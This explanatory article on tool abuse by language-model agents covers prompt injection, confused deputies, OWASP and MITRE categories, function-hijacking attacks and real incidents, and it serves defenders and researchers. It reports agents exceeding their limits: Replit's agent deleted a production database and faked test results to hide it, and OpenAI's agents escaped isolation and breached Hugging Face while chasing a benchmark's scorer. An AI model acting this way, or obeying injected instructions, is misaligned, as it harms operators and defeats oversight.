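# Tool and Function Abuse in Language Model Agents

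## How an agent turns text into actions

Tool abuse is the use of an AI agent's legitimate tools for an effect that the people who deployed the agent did not intend. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests. A tool, or function, is one operation the model can request by name, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. In the typical case, all the software works correctly, but the agent reads text that an outsider has put in an email or on a web page and then uses one of its tools for the outsider's purposes.

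### One cycle, step by step

A language model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out every action. It assembles the model's input, decides which tool calls to allow and runs them. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) call the part of the harness that keeps this loop going the "orchestrator". Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The operator (the person or organisation that configures and deploys the agent) specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model chooses when to request one.

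A cycle begins when the harness sends the model the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tool descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a description consists of a name, a plain-language explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic advises writing at least three or four sentences of prose per tool and considers this prose by far the biggest influence on how well the model uses the tool. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so it cannot account for a side effect that the description leaves out.

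Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Instead of an answer, the model returns a structured request, and the harness later attaches a result to it. The example comes from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*:

| Part of the call | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_weather | The model, choosing from the operator's list |
| Arguments | location: San Francisco, CA; unit: celsius | The model, filling in the schema |
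| Result | 15 degrees | The weather function, which the harness runs |

The request also carries an identifier, so that the harness can match each result to the right call.

When the model requests a tool call, the harness can compare the call with a list of permitted ones, ask a person to approve it, or run it without a check. The basic loop that Anthropic sets out for developers runs the tool without a check, so an operator who wants one has to build it or choose a harness that includes it. However, Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, so the operator can decide whether to enable these tools but ordinarily cannot inspect a call until it has finished.

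Next, the harness sends the model the original messages, the model's request and the new result. It has to resend everything because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or reaches some limit. If a call fails, the harness returns the error message as the result and the loop continues. Anthropic reports that Claude will typically correct an invalid request and try two or three more times before stopping.

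Because of this resending, a web page that the agent fetched in the second round is still part of the input in the ninth, when the model decides whom to email. In a long session, the input can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, and the harness then has to cut or condense something. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that the operator's safety instructions, which come at the beginning, may be lost.

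Operators don't have to write all their tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, Anthropic created MCP and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client on the agent's side sends it requests. The calls have the same form as the weather example. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* shows a call to a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". Since the version of 28 July 2026, requests no longer depend on a lasting session, and each one repeats the tool's name in a header outside the main body. Intermediate software can use the header to identify the tool, and the server rejects the request if the header and body disagree.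 MCP specifies how calls are sent, but the operator must still judge whether to trust the tool's author and the text the tool returns.

### One stream of text

The harness holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and a fetched web page as separate objects, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. OpenAI's guide to the input format of its gpt-oss models shows a full example, in which the instructions, the tool definitions, a question about the weather, the tool call and its result form one continuous text. Special markers show where each message starts and stops, and a label gives its role. OpenAI ranks the five roles for cases of conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool.

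Other developers divide the model's input slightly differently. Anthropic combines the tool definitions and the operator's instructions into one system prompt. It returns tool results to Claude in a message with the role "user", where an inner label distinguishes them from what the user typed.

Developers train models to respect these labels, but nothing forces a model to do so. By contrast, programmers can completely prevent SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. They use parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can only treat the field's content as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models offer no equivalent, since all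 a model does with its input is predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

There is some direct evidence that the labels are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained small classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the passages in which the model reasoned to itself registered as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as coming from the user. The scores depended on how the passages sounded,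 and the labels made almost no difference. That case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in the others they probed.

In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data to an outsider, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Current models do not obey every command they read. Ye and colleagues also gave agents a web page to summarise, with a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, which had a rate of 26%. When they added text in the style of a more trusted role, the rates rose to between 56 and 70%. They interpret this to mean that training teaches models to recognise familiar attacks more than to keep track of who is speaking, and the gap between the two results fits this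 explanation well.

Advice on labelling is therefore unsettled. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to deliver third-party content only as tool results, because Claude is trained to be sceptical of instructions that appear there. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports a small test of a closely related idea, presenting untrusted text as the result of an invented tool call, on a few common tasks with current models. The wrapping showed no benefit and often made results worse. Both could be right, since Anthropic's advice covers only its own models, but an operator would still be unwise to rely on a label to stop injected instructions.

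An operator can assume that the barrier will sometimes fail. David C estimates the damage from a successful attack as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers should have only the tools one would give a stranger. Few useful assistants meet that standard, which suggests that operators routinely accept considerable risk.

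### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that compete with those of its operator or user. In direct injection, the user supplies these instructions, as when a customer tells a shop's support agent to ignore its refund limit and pay out. In indirect injection, they arrive in content that the agent reads. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who the adversary is, which is the user in direct injection and a third party in indirect injection. Vetting users does not prevent indirect injection, because the user is already trustworthy and the untrustworthy text comes from someone else.

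People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined it to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. When a user tricks the model directly, he calls it jailbreaking and treats it as a separate issue.

The second idea is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the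 compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Every component had followed its rules. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, with no way to state which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would then have written the debugging output using a reference the user provided, and a user with no right to the billing file could not have provided a reference to it.

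OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a volunteer organisation that publishes advice on software security, applies the idea to agents. In its example, an attacker persuades an agent to run a database query that the attacker has no permission to run. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". The Tymshare compiler could be fixed because its programmers could find each place where it wrote a file and decide whose authority applied. But a language model's next action depends on all the text it receives, mixed together, and no line of code ties that action to the operator, the user or the web page.

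Willison's term "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, covers only data theft. It describes an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant can have all three, so it might follow instructions in a stranger's message to forward its owner's password-reset emails. Willison points out that data can also leave by less obvious routes, such as loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click.

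He lists 14 products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers demonstrated such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025. He says that vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the outbound route. An operator who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to make such a fix. The trifecta is a useful test because operators can apply it by checking the configuration, without guessing how an attacker will phrase things. It doesn't cover every risk, since an agent with no outbound route can still delete files.

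### The vocabulary of code hosting and credentials

Many of the agents with the most powerful tools work on software, so describing what can go wrong with them requires some software terms.

A repository contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. Most projects keep theirs on a hosting service such as GitHub, where a repository can be public or private. An issue is a post attached to a repository, usually a bug report or a request. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the repository. It has a title, a description and a comment thread, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue or a pull request, so both are untrusted content for an agent that reads them.

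Continuous integration (CI) means building and testing code automatically whenever it changes. A CI job is an automated task that the hosting service starts when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening a pull request. The job runs on a machine called a runner. Some teams now use an agent inside the job to review changes or sort incoming issues. A stranger's post can therefore start an agent when no employee is present.

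An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password (it is unrelated to the tokens a model reads). Whoever holds it can do whatever it permits until it expires or its owner revokes it. Developers often store access tokens in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This keeps the tokens out of the code, where anyone with access to the repository could read them. But a program normally passes its environment variables to the commands it launches, so an agent that can run shell commands can often read the tokens too. The service that receives a request checks what the token permits but cannot determine who originated the request. According to OWASP, agents often work under machine accounts and keys of this kind, which may lack the session-by-session oversight that human logins get.

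One of Willison's examples illustrates most of these terms. Researchers found that GitHub's official MCP server gave an agent tools to read issues in public repositories, read the user's private repositories, and create pull requests. Even with each tool working normally, an attacker could file a public issue with instructions that could lead the agent to copy private material into a pull request the attacker could read.

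## Deciding whether an incident counts as tool abuse

When an agent deletes files or sends out customer records, its operator has to identify the kind of failure because different kinds need different fixes. The operator would revoke a stolen access token or uninstall a malicious plug-in, but an agent that obeyed a stranger's email probably needs fewer tools. Published definitions settle most cases, but they conflict over one large group, in which an agent does harm with its own tools without having been tricked.

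### Definitions with and without an attacker

OWASP's threat guide gives the narrower definition. Tool misuse, the second of its 17 threats, occurs when attackers use deceptive prompts to make an agent abuse its tools within its existing permissions. In the simplest example, an attacker manipulates a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The reservation function works and the agent has permission to call it, but the number of seats is wrong.

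OWASP considers such attacks hard to detect because an agent can chain several actions that each look legitimate. A customer service agent might retrieve the records of high-value customers and then send them out through an automated email system. Looking up customers and sending email are both part of its job, so a monitor that checks one call at a time would probably allow both.

The broader definition comes from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks compiled with more than 100 contributors and released in December 2025. Its second entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02), covers misuse of legitimate tools through "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs", according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Only the manipulated outputs imply an attacker, since an agent can misread an ambiguous instruction or combine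 two tools in a harmful order on its own. A training course from the security company Snyk, *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, adds flawed planning to the causes. However, OWASP's press release announcing the list (OWASP, 2025) described tool misuse and other threats as ways for attackers to subvert an agent.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The closest entry to tool abuse, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, describes an adversary using access to an agent to invoke its tools. As with the confused deputy, the agent may have tools that its users cannot reach directly. A separate entry, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers deletion. Both entries involve an adversary, so an agent that wipes a disk by mistake fits neither.

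Other organisations include accidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) treats both attacks on agents and accidental harm to users from misaligned actions as agent security issues. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, argues that tool misuse can happen without an attacker. An agent that meets a missing file, mismatched credential or unclear instruction may improvise a fix instead of asking, and the fix can be disastrous even when the agent's reasoning is coherent.

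The broad definition is more useful to an operator. When someone notices the damage, it is often unclear whether an outsider was involved, and removing a delete function prevents unwanted deletions whether the agent was tricked or made a mistake. But the operator should still record whether there was an attacker, because an attacker who succeeds once may try again with different wording or use the same text against other companies. The record also helps the operator choose a fix, since a filter for injected instructions won't stop an agent from misreading its own user.

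### Neighbouring categories

Excessive agency is a condition of a system, whereas tool abuse is an event. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the main causes of excessive agency as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant that only has to summarise mail but can also delete it has excessive agency as soon as it is deployed, even if it never deletes anything. Tool abuse can also happen without excessive agency. For example, a shop's support agent needs its refund tool, even if a customer can persuade it to exceed the refund limit.

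People disagree about how much agency is excessive. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, argues in an article by the software security company ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. That may be a fair point about an agent that maintains software, but it doesn't seem to justify giving the mail assistant a delete function.

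Stolen privileges fall under two of OWASP's headings. In privilege compromise, an attacker exploits a weakness in how a system manages permissions. For example, the attacker persuades an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then uses a misconfiguration to keep them. In agent identity compromise, the attacker obtains the agent's credentials and uses them directly. The model may never process any of the attacker's text, in which case its training and instructions can't stop the attack.

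Unexpected code execution is harder to separate from tool abuse. OWASP uses the term for attacks that exploit the environment where AI-generated code runs, but its examples of tool misuse include an injected prompt that leads an agent to run a malicious command with its shell tool. A workable rule is that if the operator gave the agent a tool for running commands, using it to run an attacker's command is tool abuse. If the harness ran the model's output as code when it was supposed to treat it as plain text, the fault is in the harness, and the operator should fix it there.

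In a supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with a component before the agent uses it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* places attacks on the tools themselves in this category. A poisoned tool may contain malicious code, or instructions that change how the agent calls its other tools. An incident can therefore start as a supply-chain compromise and continue as abuse of an email function that no one tampered with.

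OWASP uses "rogue agent" in two senses. In its threat guide, rogue agents are malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), the post that launched the list, uses the term for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The threat guide puts these in a separate category, misaligned and deceptive behaviours, which it describes inconsistently. In its summary table, the behaviour arises without direct malicious input, but the longer description begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection.

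### Four questions, in order

An operator can get past much of this confusion by asking the same questions about every incident, in a fixed order.

1. **Was the tool legitimate?** The operator should check that the tool, and the software and standing instructions around it, were what they were supposed to be. If someone had tampered with them, the incident is a supply-chain compromise, whatever else followed.
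2. **Was the call within the agent's permissions?** What matters here is what the access controls allowed. A line in the system prompt forbidding deletion is not a permission in this sense, because the model can fail to follow it. If the agent or an attacker got around a control, the incident is a privilege compromise or some other form of unauthorised access. If an outsider made the call with the agent's credentials, it is identity theft.
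3. **Whose intention did the effect serve?** If the deployer wanted the effect, this is not tool abuse, however harmful the result. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats malicious actors who use agents to mount cyberattacks as a separate problem. If the effect served an outsider, or nobody, it is tool abuse.
4. **Was there an attacker?** The answer doesn't decide whether the incident counts, but it does affect the response. It can also differ from what the effect suggests. An attacker might plant instructions to steal a file, and the agent might garble them and delete the file instead, which helps no one.

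The table applies the questions to five cases. The seats, the administrator rights and the stolen token are OWASP's scenarios. MITRE mentions the poisoned server as a successful attack. The deleted drive comes from *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by the security company Adversa AI. The guide describes a developer in December 2025 asking Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache.

| Case | Legitimate tool? | Within permissions? | Whose intention? | Attacker? | Classification |
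|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one | Yes | Yes | The attacker's | Yes | Tool abuse |
| A coding assistant, told to clear a cache, deletes a whole drive | Yes | Yes | Nobody's | No | Tool abuse without an attacker |
| An agent takes on temporary administrator rights, and an attacker keeps them | Yes | At first | The attacker's | Yes | Privilege compromise |
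| An attacker finds an agent's token in badly configured cloud storage and logs in to other services | The agent calls none | No, the attacker is impersonating the agent | The attacker's | Yes | Identity theft |
| A poisoned MCP server sends out a user's private data | No | Not needed | The attacker's | Yes | Supply-chain compromise |

The permissions question causes the most trouble in practice, because what a system allows can differ from what its owner meant to allow. In one OWASP example, an agent has access to several company systems, and an attacker uses it to get from personnel data to finance data because the limits between them were not properly enforced. OWASP classifies this as privilege compromise, but if the software permitted every call, it could equally be called tool abuse made possible by excessive agency. Either label works, provided the operator records that the limit was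 intended but not enforced.

Intention can also be hard to judge. OWASP describes an agent that obtained confidential information about mergers and used it to trade shares illegally. A deployer's intention normally includes limits on the means, so even if the trades served the firm's general aim of making money, this is tool abuse without an attacker unless the firm wanted insider trading.

### Conflicting labels for the same incidents

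OWASP has not applied its own categories consistently. In December 2025, Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the Top 10 with a revised threat guide, which they described as synchronised with it. Their launch post uses Amazon Q, a coding assistant, as its example of tool misuse because an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into its source code, but the guide classifies the same incident as a supply-chain attack. The post also gives the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent as an example of a rogue agent, while the guide classifies it as a supply-chain attack.

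The post also lists the exploit of GitHub's MCP server under supply-chain vulnerabilities. Willison's account of that attack involves no tampering with the tools, so under the four questions it counts as tool abuse with an attacker. The Amazon Q incident is a supply-chain compromise because someone had altered the product itself. The Replit incident is the most debatable. No outsider manipulated the agent, and OWASP blames poor separation between the test and production environments and tools that ran without isolation. It therefore counts as tool abuse without an attacker, in a system with excessive agency. OWASP also reports that the agent produced false test results to hide the failure, which explains why someone might prefer the label "rogue agent".

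Several security companies treat similar accidents as tool misuse. Adversa AI uses the deleted drive to introduce ASI02 and stresses that no attacker was involved. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* lists a deleted production database among the consequences of agents misusing their tools. These companies sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to prefer a broad reading, but that reading also fits Microsoft's summary of ASI02.

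Tampering with tools can also be classified in two ways. According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, another vendor's guide, one of OWASP's seven attack patterns for tool misuse is altering a tool's description so that the agent calls it with unintended arguments. MITRE would treat that as a supply chain attack.

The categories overlap because they describe different parts of an incident. "Supply chain" refers to how the attacker got in, "tool misuse" to how the harm happened, and "rogue agent" to the agent's behaviour. One incident can fit all three, so an operator should record the answers to the four questions as well as a label. Teams that choose different labels can then still compare cases.

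### The Hugging Face break-in

The hardest recent case to classify involved OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, during internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

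In this account, no outsider manipulated the models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, and that OpenAI described them as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR, a research organisation that OpenAI asked to examine the incident, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Under either explanation, the agents were pursuing their assigned test in a way that OpenAI had not intended.

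The tools themselves don't seem to have been at fault, since OpenAI attributes the break-in to the models' actions and to weaknesses in its infrastructure. The agents defeated the controls that defined their permissions, so the incident is not tool misuse as OWASP's threat guide defines it. The absence of an attacker also rules that out. The incident still counts as tool abuse on the broadest definition, because OpenAI did not intend the effect. It should mainly be classified as unauthorised access by a misaligned agent, which corresponds to misaligned behaviour in OWASP's threat guide and a rogue agent in its Top 10.

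The answer is much simpler for Hugging Face because an outside party entered its systems without permission. Its defenders faced an intrusion whether or not a person had ordered it. An incident can thus have one classification for the agent's operator and another for the victim.

The distinction matters for prevention. Against ordinary tool abuse, an operator can narrow the agent's permissions and expect the access controls to hold. If the agent can defeat those controls, narrower permissions offer less protection, and the operator also needs stronger isolation and monitoring that would catch an attempt early. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company judged the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports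 that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, part of the fault was running capable agents without those guardrails.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their independent 91-page analysis can therefore test OpenAI's account of the attack, but not its account of how the behaviour developed in the preceding months.

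### The 2026 ranking and its incident records

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of a different list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with its own tools and memory. Excessive agency is on the applications list, with a cross-reference to the agentic list.

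It rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose further in Invicti's listing, from tenth to sixth, though Invicti calls the move to third the biggest climb.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told ReversingLabs that software classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records, about 86%. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the result and the incident data one-quarter. Invicti, which quotes the 2026 document, gives the same figures, while OWASP's September press release (OWASP, 2026) refers only to "thousands" of incidents. These sources are good evidence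 that the figures are the project's own, but they don't show how accurately the classifiers sorted the records.

The project's leaders said they gave the data a low weight so that one noisy year could not override practitioners' collective judgement. But the weights alone are not enough to reproduce the ranking. Prompt injection came first in the vote and would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so a weighted average of its two ranks would be at least 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry on which the vote and data fully agree. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it at the top of the list. The project must have combined something other than ranks, such as scores that reflect how strongly voters favoured each risk, or made a further adjustment.

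The biggest difference between practitioners' rankings and the incident records was on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the rankings but near the top in the records. Prompt injection was higher in the practitioners' rankings than in the records. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if victims didn't report attacks or if whoever wrote the record described the result without finding the cause. For example, when a hidden instruction in an email leads an agent to leak a contract, the record may mention only the leak.

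Excessive agency's third-place ranking has stronger support. In a statement for OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents, but Invicti makes the same observation. Operators have good reason to take the ranking seriously, though it doesn't show how likely any particular deployment is to fail.

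Public records can show that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, and can reveal one that practitioners have underrated. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many attacks fail. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in widely used products, so they tend to omit cases where a company gave its own private agent too much access. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, maps every incident to both OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and a US government risk framework. Its charts are useful for finding similar cases, but the count for any category depends on the same judgements that put Replit under two different headings in a single month. An operator who wants a rate has to calculate it from the deployment's own logs, which include the tool calls that went right.

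## How tool abuse differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce or do something its developer trained it to refuse. Incident lists and security products often group jailbreaks with tool abuse because in both cases a model does something it shouldn't. But an operator who has prepared for one may have done very little to prepare for the other.

Discussions of this difference usually start from Willison's (2024) blog post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, which defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as attacking the safety filters built into the model. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions.

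Even specialists found it hard to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts a discussion on X that began when Riley Goodside presented an invisible-text attack. Another participant asked whether this was prompt injection, and the exchange, including Willison's answer, changed the author's mind about the two terms.

Two official catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, still class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar, a security vendor, sees some logic in this because both attacks rely on crafted input, but it complains that companies advertise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. A buyer could get a filter that catches users who ask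 for malware but lets a malicious bug report through.

Willison's distinction concerns how an attack reaches the model. Tool abuse is defined by its effect, so distinguishing it from a jailbreak requires comparing more than how the attacks reach the model.

### Six points of comparison

In a jailbreak, for example, a user disguises a request for malware until a chat model writes it. Tool abuse can happen when a maintainer has set up an agent to handle bug reports on a public repository. A stranger files a report containing commands, and the agent runs them and posts the output, which includes an access token, in the public comment thread.

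| Point | Jailbreak: a user obtains malware | Tool abuse: a bug report makes an agent publish a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A stranger who never talks to the agent directly |
| Who suffers the harm | People whose computers the malware later infects | The maintainer, and anyone who relies on what the token protects |
| Which rule the attack breaks | The developer's rule against writing malware | The operator's intention that the token stay private |
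| What success looks like | Forbidden text | A changed state of the world: the token is public |
| Whether each step looks harmless alone | Usually not, since the finished program is harmful | Yes: reading a report, running a command and posting a comment are all routine |
| Which component can prevent it | The model, with any filters around it | The harness, and the permissions it works with |

Who the attacker is affects what a provider can do afterwards. A provider that detects a jailbreak can close the user's account. In the bug-report case, the requests to the model come from the maintainer's account, so closing it would punish the victim. But the attacker in tool abuse can also be the user, as when a customer talks a shop's support agent into exceeding its refund limit. This is still tool abuse because the shop owns the tool and loses the money.

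The two attacks also differ in who has a reason to prevent them. After a jailbreak, the user who wanted malware is satisfied with the result, and the victims may have no relationship with the developer. When tool abuse leaks a token, the maintainer bears much of the loss, so an operator has a direct interest in preventing tool abuse even if nobody else insists on it.

Developers can write one rule against malware and train it into a model for every customer. They can't do this for a rule about whether an access token may leave a machine, because the answer depends on the deployment and the operator may never have written it down. The same command output might be fine to post in one company's private repository but disastrous in another's public one.

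Testers can normally tell whether a jailbreak worked by reading the model's reply. After tool abuse, the agent's last message may say only that it has answered the bug report, so testers have to check the comment thread for the leaked token. The remedy also differs, because someone may already have copied the token. The maintainer has to revoke it as well as delete the comment.

Jailbreaks can also use steps that look harmless, so this difference is one of degree. A user can split a request for malware into parts that each look innocent, but a filter can still examine the finished program. With the bug report, there may be no single object that a filter could recognise as harmful. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a real version of this sequence, which Elad Meged of Novee Security ran against three AI vendors' own repositories.

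Finally, a maintainer can prevent the leak without improving the model. If the harness never gives the token to the job that handles bug reports, even a completely deceived agent can't publish it. Requiring a person to approve each public comment would also help, provided that person reads it. Neither measure would do much about the malware, because the harmful part is the model's reply, which the user is entitled to see.

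### Why refusal training carries over only in part

Refusal training works best when a request is recognisably harmful. A request for malware usually is, regardless of who makes it or where the answer goes. But reading a file or posting a comment is harmful only in some contexts, and a model that always refused to do these things would be useless as an agent.

A colleague might ask the maintainer's agent to post the settings of a test machine so that others can help with a fault. The agent would read a file and post its contents, possibly using exactly the same two tool calls as the attack. Whether the calls are safe depends on who can see the thread, whether the file contains a working token and who asked for it to be posted. The model may have no reliable information about any of this, but the harness can check whether the repository is public, search the text for anything that looks like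 a token, and record which inputs came from strangers.

Some refusal training does carry over to tool use. A model trained to refuse requests for malware may also refuse to install it, and commands that wipe a computer's logs can look suspicious in almost any setting. An injected instruction to do something like this works only if the model both accepts the instruction and overlooks the harm. This suggests that attackers have good reason to prefer routine actions.

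Developers also train models specifically to resist injection, but this differs from training them to refuse harmful requests. The model has to learn to recognize when an ordinary request comes from someone with no right to make it. Ye and colleagues found that attackers can often get around such training by imitating a more trusted role. A model's good record of refusing harmful questions doesn't show that it will resist injection.

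### Jailbreaks that involve tools

The distinction is less clear when a jailbroken model has tools. *AgentHarm*, a 2024 benchmark, measured what agents do when malicious users direct them. As in an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to break the developer's rules, but success can include actions as well as text.

*AgentHarm*'s results for particular models are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times. Its design also limits what an operator can learn from it, because a model could refuse every malicious user and still follow malicious instructions in a stranger's bug report. In that case, the maintainer who started the agent has no malicious purpose for the model to detect.

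Another 2024 study, *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, used function arguments to jailbreak models. Because the model writes the arguments, forbidden text can appear there instead of in the reply. Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, describe the method as using tool calling as a Trojan horse. The harm is complete once the model has written the argument, whether or not the harness runs the tool, so this is a jailbreak and not tool abuse, despite the 2024 study's title. The natural defence is to apply the same content filters to arguments as to replies.

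Belkhiter and colleagues' function hijacking attack adapts GCG, an automated jailbreak method from 2023. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model likely to produce a chosen output. It does this by minimising −log P(target output | input), where P is the probability that the model assigns to the target. In a jailbreak, the target is typically the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request, whereas in function hijacking it is the name of the tool that the attacker wants the model to call.

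A jailbreaker controls the whole prompt, while a function hijacker controls only the description of one tool, for instance through a compromised MCP server, and never sees what the user types. In one of the paper's examples, the model should have listed the Slack channels but instead called the function for posting a message. Both functions are legitimate, so refusal training gives the model no reason to refuse the call.

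The researchers tested the attack on a standard set of tasks in which a model must choose among two to four functions. With queries they had not used to prepare the string, they got four models to call the attacker's function in 62.5% to 81.9% of attempts. The rate fell to between 11.2% and 27.6% when they tried a string on a model they had not prepared it for.

These were small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the attack mainly relies on access to a model's internals. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the risk to an agent built on a large commercial model, but they show that someone can misdirect a tool call without writing anything that resembles a harmful request.

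### The Mexican government breach

A well-known recent case of a malicious user directing an agent is a campaign against the Mexican government. The security company Gambit Security found that attackers breached nine federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for most of the hands-on work and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen documents. More than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, and Gambit attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude.

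The attackers wrote a 17,550-line program that passed data from 305 internal servers through OpenAI's model and produced 2,597 reports. They then gave these reports to Claude to guide the next steps.

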